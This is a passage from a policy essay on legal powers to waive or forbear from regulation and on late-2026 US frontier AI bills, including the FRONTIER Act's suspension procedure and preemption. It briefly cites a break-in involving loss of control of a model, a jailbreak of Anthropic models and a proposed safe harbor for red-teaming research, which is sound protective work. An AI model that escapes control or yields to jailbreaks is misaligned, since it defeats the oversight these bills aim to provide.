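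| Adopt a rule that officials can lift | 40 − 10 = 30 | −3 | 3.6 |

Officials with the power to lift the rule may use it when the risk is real, either by mistake or because companies press them to. The rule would then have prevented only the first 20 of harm at a cost of 3, for a gain of 17 instead of 30. If officials do this a fraction *q* of the time when the risk is real, the liftable rule is worth 3.6 − 2.6*q*. It remains better than waiting unless *q* exceeds about 62%.

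This comparison overstates the value of waiting because it assumes that the legislature acts as soon as it learns the truth. If it acts only half the time, waiting is worth 1, which is what the liftable rule is worth even if officials always wrongly lift it. If nobody learns anything during the year, waiting is worth nothing, because the legislature would still see a 20% risk, with only 20 of harm left to prevent, and a rule costing 10 would be even less worthwhile than before.

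A permanent rule is best when the risk is likely and officials are unreliable. If the probability of the risk is one half, a permanent rule is better than one officials can lift when they would lift it wrongly more than 54% of the time. Congress made roughly that judgment about failing banks in 1991, when it required regulators to act once a bank's capital fell below set levels.

The numbers are invented, but they show that the argument for waiting depends on somebody collecting evidence in the meantime. ICLE agrees that agencies should do this, but it also wants Congress to stop states from regulating how developers design and train models, which could end one of the few systems that require developers to report anything. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) also argues from the history of the internet that early choices about a technology shape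 its later development, so a legislature that waits may lose its best options.

### The forbearance power of 1996

The Communications Act of 1934 required telephone companies to file their prices with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Once long-distance companies began to compete, the FCC came to see the filings as a burden that also helped rivals watch each other's prices. It excused every long-distance company except AT&T, the dominant one, and AT&T objected. The FCC cited its power under the act to "modify" the filing requirement.

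In *MCI v. AT&T* (1994), the Supreme Court ruled 5–3 against the FCC. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that to modify something means to change it moderately, and that the FCC had instead made "a fundamental revision of the statute". He thought it very unlikely that Congress would have used such a mild word to let the FCC decide whether to regulate an industry's prices. Justice John Paul Stevens, in dissent, thought Congress had given the FCC enough flexibility to deal with a market that had changed completely since 1934.

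Congress responded in 1996 by giving the FCC the power it had lacked. The FCC must forbear from applying a provision of the statute, or one of its own rules, to a telecommunications company or service if it finds that:

- it does not need to enforce the provision to keep prices and practices just, reasonable and free of unreasonable discrimination;
- it does not need to enforce the provision to protect consumers;
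- forbearance is consistent with the public interest, including its effect on competition.

A company can petition the FCC for forbearance, and the FCC must explain its decision in writing. If it does not deny the petition within a year, or fifteen months if it extends the deadline, the petition is granted automatically.

The FCC soon used the new power to end price filings by long-distance companies, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2000. Six years earlier, the FCC had lost in court on nearly the same policy. The policy became lawful because Congress had since authorized it and stated the tests it had to meet.

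The deadline protected companies from delay, but it also let relief take effect without the reasons the statute required or the court review it allowed. In 2006 the FCC split two to two on Verizon's petition to escape certain rules on broadband services for businesses. The deadline passed and Verizon won automatically. Competitors sued, but the appeals court refused to review the outcome because the FCC had not taken any action.

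ICLE describes the opposite problem at the federal auto safety regulator, which can exempt a limited number of vehicles from safety standards if they are at least as safe as vehicles that meet them. General Motors asked for an exemption for a self-driving car in January 2018. The regulator took 15 months to ask the public for comments, and the company withdrew its request in 2020 without an answer. An agency without a deadline can refuse a request by waiting. A better deadline would force the agency to decide, and would let either side ask a court to order a decision if it didn't.

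### Net neutrality

The FCC made its largest use of the power in its 2015 net neutrality rules. Classifying broadband as a telecommunications service would also have subjected it to rules written for the old telephone monopoly, including price filings. The FCC therefore set aside 27 provisions of the statute and more than 700 of its own rules, and an appeals court upheld the order in 2016. The power to forbear made more regulation possible in this case, because the FCC could apply a burdensome old statute to a new industry without applying all of it.

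The FCC repealed the rules in 2018, a new majority restored them in 2024, and a different appeals court struck them down in January 2025. The forbearance clause did not cause these reversals, although opponents of agency discretion sometimes cite them against forbearance. Each reversal depended on whether broadband was a "telecommunications service", which the statute did not clearly settle. For about two decades, courts let the FCC choose a reasonable reading. After *Loper Bright*, the court that ruled in 2025 interpreted the statute itself. If Congress had settled the definition, the FCC could still have forborne, but it would have had to justify each decision under the three tests.

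An AI statute could have the same weakness if it leaves open who counts as a frontier developer. Officials could then change the policy by reinterpreting that term, whatever conditions the statute sets for forbearance.

### Waivers that remake a statute

*In Defense of Big Waiver* (2013), by the law professors David Barron and Todd Rakoff, distinguishes an ordinary waiver, in which an agency relieves one company from a rule that fits it badly, from a "big waiver", in which Congress writes detailed requirements and lets an agency decide whether they should apply at all. The FCC's 1996 power is an example of a big waiver. Barron and Rakoff think such powers are constitutional, and often useful because Congress can settle on a concrete policy without fearing that the country will be stuck with it.

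Federal education law shows the risk that an official will use a power to waive requirements to create new ones. The No Child Left Behind Act, signed in 2002, required schools to bring every student up to standard in reading and math by 2014. No state was going to meet that goal, and Congress could not agree on a replacement for the act. In 2011 the education secretary offered waivers, but only to states that adopted policies he favored, such as evaluating teachers partly by their students' progress. More than 40 states accepted. Washington State lost its waiver in 2014 because its legislature would not change its teacher evaluations. In 2015 Congress replaced the act and barred such conditions.

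The harsher a statute's default rule, the more an official can demand for lifting it. If a statute banned all frontier models unless an official waived the ban, developers would agree to almost any terms. A legislature can limit this bargaining by listing the conditions officials may attach to a waiver.

Daniel Deacon's *Administrative Forbearance* (2016) defends statutory powers like the FCC's, partly by comparing them with simple nonenforcement. An agency using such a power must show that it has met the tests Congress set, and courts can review its reasons. Forbearance also protects the company more than nonenforcement does, because the duty no longer applies and private plaintiffs cannot sue over it.

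The Administrative Conference's 2017 advice would make ordinary waivers more like this. It called for published reasons, stated durations and equal treatment, and encouraged agencies to consider asking for public comments before granting a waiver. Comments would matter most for a frontier AI waiver, since perhaps six companies might ask for one and each would have a strong interest in what its rivals got. But the advice isn't binding, so a statute would have to make it a requirement.

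### Sandboxes in Utah, Texas and Congress

Utah created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024, which can sign agreements relaxing state rules for companies while they test a product. An agreement lasts up to a year, and the office can extend it once for another year. In January 2026 the state announced an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews routine prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system works alone. This gives the state evidence before it decides whether to change the rule for everyone.

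Since January 2026, Texas has allowed sandbox tests of up to 36 months. Participants report every quarter, and the state may not punish them under the laws it has waived. The statute also bars officials from waiving some provisions, including its own bans on AI systems designed to encourage self-harm or crime.

Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would create a federal version under the White House science office. Companies could ask for a two-year waiver or modification of a federal rule and renew it four times, for a total of ten years. An agency that missed the deadline to respond would be treated as having no objection, and the science office could overrule an agency that refused. The bill repeats the weakness that gave Verizon its automatic win, and it moves the final decision from the agency that knows the rule to one close to the president. Ten years is also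 a long time for an experiment, particularly if a company can show after two that its product is safe, since the agency could then change the rule.

All three programs suit a hospital or a lender that wants to use AI despite an older rule. They offer frontier developers much less, because a sandbox can only relax duties that exist, and federal law has none written for frontier models. Britain's financial sandbox seems to have helped firms raise money, but the evidence does not show whether participants behaved more safely.

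### Liability protection in exchange for oversight

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that government license private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that did would be protected from tort suits (claims for injury or damage) when customers misused their models. Civil rights and consumer protection law would still apply. Government could license several bodies, which would compete on cost, methods and technical standards.

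Ball prefers private bodies because he doubts that a central regulator could adapt fast enough. But if these bodies compete, developers may choose the most lenient one, as Countrywide did when it changed banking regulators. Ball's answer is that government could revoke the license of a body that ignored violations. Every developer certified by that body would then lose its protection, so developers would have a reason to avoid careless bodies. That threat may be hard to carry out if one body has certified most of the industry, because revoking its license would punish careful developers along with careless ones.

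Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* objects that no market of independent private checkers exists yet. The advocacy group wants government to do the checking first and hand it over gradually if a good market develops. This seems the safer order, although the government would have to hire experts whom developers also want and can pay far more.

Ball's safe harbor would also need precise conditions. Ohio's cybersecurity defense, which depends on expert testimony about whether a company's program was good enough, seems to have had little effect. A company could more easily prove in court that it held a certificate. But if certificates were easy to get, they would remove the threat of a lawsuit without making anybody safer.

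A smaller safe harbor would protect outside researchers who test models. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, points out that companies' terms of service often forbid the tests that would expose a model's flaws. Researchers risk losing their accounts or being sued under computer-crime law. Longpre and colleagues ask companies to promise not to sue or suspend researchers who act in good faith and follow the usual rules for disclosing flaws. Bommasani and colleagues also recommend safe harbors for outside evaluators.

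The Justice Department already has a nonenforcement policy of this kind. In 2022 it told prosecutors not to bring charges under the main federal hacking statute over good-faith security research. A later attorney general could withdraw the policy, and it doesn't stop a company from suing under the same statute. Congress could fix both problems with a short amendment. Unlike most relief from AI rules, the amendment would help regulators learn more.

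### Rules that wait until compliance is cheap

O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, suggest a different way to handle the choice between acting early and waiting. They say they are generally on opposite sides of the debate over AI regulation, but they agree that AI systems will soon do much of the compliance work, such as testing models, monitoring for incidents and filing reports. A legislature could therefore pass a rule now with what they call an automatability trigger, so that it takes effect only when compliance has become cheap.

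Their sample bill would fine anyone who exports, without authorization, the weights of a model that makes it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. It would apply only to models that cost more than $10 million in computing power to train. Human experts now do much of the testing for this ability, at a price that large companies can afford but small ones may not be able to. The rule would therefore start one month after the commerce secretary determined that any covered company could buy an automated test for at most $10,000 per model. The secretary would also have to find that the test wrongly flagged no more than 1% of harmless models and missed no more than 1% of dangerous ones.

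This would limit how much each company pays, not just which companies pay, as a compute threshold does. It would also give AI companies a reason to build the test. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge the main danger, which is that models that can help make a pathogen may arrive before the test does. Their trigger depends on the cost of the rule, not the size of the risk. In the numerical example, this would be like waiting for the cost to fall below 10 while the harm of 40 kept accumulating.

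The sample wording also leaves the determination to the secretary's "reasonable discretion" and sets no deadline. A secretary who disliked the rule could block it by never deciding that the test was good enough. A legislature could prevent this by setting a date on which the rule takes effect anyway, or by letting a regulator start it early after publishing evidence of danger.

### The bills in Congress

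Several frontier AI proposals were circulating in Congress by late 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released *The Great American AI Act* (2026) as a discussion draft. In July, they and four other House members introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which is based on the draft's core. In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarized its terms from a Reuters report in September, before the senators had published any text.

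| Proposal | Coverage | Official discretion | Expiry | State laws | Courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June House draft | Models above 10^26 operations, with duties that depend on revenue | Commerce Department's AI center writes voluntary standards | Preemption ends after three years | Blocks state rules on developing models, spares rules on using them | State attorneys general can enforce the federal duties |
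| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Models above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for developers above revenue and spending lines | Commerce can raise the thresholds, license verifiers and suspend a model | Suspensions lapse after 45 or 90 days; the rest has no end date | Blocks state duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Developers can challenge a final suspension; state attorneys general can sue developers |
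| Senate draft, as reported | Models with the most advanced capabilities | Government can block a release; senators still disagree on how far | None reported | Overrides state AI laws | Companies can challenge a blocked release |

A fourth proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is still an outline. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, from both parties, published it on November 19, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). It does not yet have the operative wording that would determine how much officials can waive.

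The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed, and it would have required OpenAI to report the 2026 Hugging Face break-in to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. The act counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, notes that the June draft allowed 15 days. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that after the break-in Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, wanted to add requirements on containing models.

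### Limits on the power to stop a model

The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". It defines catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does, and "imminent" means present or impending. The secretary could issue a provisional order after a preliminary judgment, but the order would lapse within 45 days and could not be repeated on the same facts alone. A final order would need a written finding and would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding.

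Every order would have to state what, if anything, the developer could do to get it lifted. The secretary would have to lift it once the developer met those criteria or the risk had passed, and publish the reasons. A developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order.

If Congress had passed this bill before June 12, 2026, when Commerce cut off foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's two new models, Anthropic would have received the grounds for the order and the conditions for ending it, and Congress would have received a copy within three days. The order might not have met the bill's test. If the jailbreak revealed only a few minor software flaws, as Anthropic maintains, it is hard to see how it could have led to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But except on constitutional grounds, Anthropic could not have challenged the order in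 an ordinary court before Commerce lifted the restrictions 18 days later, because the bill bars courts from reviewing a provisional order until a final one replaces it.

The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other action taken on that ground. This is the clearest limit on discretion in any of the proposals, but it applies only to actions that rest wholly or substantially on that kind of risk. An official who instead cited foreign military use, as Commerce partly did in June, could argue that the limit did not apply. A private request like the one OpenAI received would be even harder to challenge, because developers that agree to such requests seldom sue.

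### How the same bill lets duties lapse

The FRONTIER Act limits leniency much less strictly than it limits suspensions. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official, could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by rule but could not lower them. The official would have to take public comments and aim to cover all developers whose work poses catastrophic risk and no others. If training became so efficient that a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations was dangerous, the official could not extend the act to it. The European Commission can move its threshold in either direction.

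Raising the federal threshold would not let states regulate the developers below it. The bill's preemption clause covers anyone who builds an AI model, including developers too small to have duties under the bill. A company that trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations would have no federal duty to report a loss of control, and no state could require it to. Any developer that the under secretary later excused would be in the same position. The FCC's forbearance clause is much narrower, because it stops state regulators only from enforcing the provision the FCC has set aside.

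The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois frontier acts as the clause's targets. States would keep their general laws, so California could still have brought its nuisance suit against OpenAI. They would also keep laws on how people use AI and on protecting children. In June the sponsors had proposed a broader, three-year ban on state rules for developing models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The narrower version has no end date, so if the federal duties became outdated, states could not fill the gap until Congress acted.

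The bill's main safety check has a similar weakness. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed independent verification organization to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. That duty starts a year after the under secretary first licenses an organization able to take on the work. The bill sets a deadline for writing the licensing rules but not for granting a license, so an under secretary who never found a good enough applicant could postpone the duty indefinitely. A fixed date, with government testers as a fallback, would prevent this.

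The new official may fail to act even without a motive. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, another LessWrong post, points out that the bill creates the position in one line of its definitions. The bill also requires the official to complete three major sets of rules within 180 days, though agencies often need more than a year for one.

Supporters see the verifiers as the bill's best feature. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, argues that they keep detailed technical standards out of the statute, so the standards can change as the technology does. The verifiers would decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That test leaves a lot of discretion to a firm that the developer selects and pays. To protect the verifiers' independence, the bill includes conflict-of-interest rules, revocable licenses and yearly GAO reports on the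 market.

The bill also reverses Ball's bargain by giving verifiers, instead of developers, a safe harbor from lawsuits over catastrophes. Injured people could sue a verifier only for willful misconduct, and not even then if the verifier had followed its duties and Commerce's rules and recommendations. Like section 259 for employers, this would protect those who follow official guidance. But when an employer relies on bad guidance, its workers lose some back pay at worst, while a verifier that approved a dangerous model could contribute to many deaths. Injured people could still sue the developer, which might be the only party left to pay.

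The bill limits federal forbearance in one useful way. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue developers for up to $1 million per violation per day, so a lenient federal administration could not suspend the duties by itself, as happened with the TikTok ban. But a federal suit would pause a state's suit over the same violation, and the state could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding result. A sympathetic U.S. attorney general could therefore protect a developer by suing it and settling cheaply. Requiring a judge to approve any settlement as fair to the public would make this harder.

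### Who supports which version

The Institute for Law & AI called the June draft the best federal attempt so far but said Congress should not pass it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and stronger federal powers, and the FRONTIER Act moved some way toward both. Groups representing industry, civil society and labor also opposed the June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

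*The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*, also on LessWrong, pointed out that the June draft would miss a developer without revenue, such as Safe Superintelligence. The FRONTIER Act addressed this gap by adding a spending test, but it counts a company as a large developer only if it also had more than $50 million in revenue over three years. A laboratory that sold nothing would still have only the lightest duties, such as reporting incidents.

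Anthropic has circulated a draft bill of its own, which Politico published in October 2026. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. Anthropic lost two models to an unexplained order, so it has good reason to want limits on such orders. But a statute that limits officials' power to act and gives them few means of acting would leave the public worse off than it is now.

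In the Senate, the main dispute is over who tests the models. Klobuchar has insisted that any agreement require developers to work with government experts on verification. The choice of tester will determine how independent the evidence is when the government decides whether to block a release, and therefore how much evidence a court has when it reviews that decision.

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Any bill that Congress does not pass before its current term ends on January 3, 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority.
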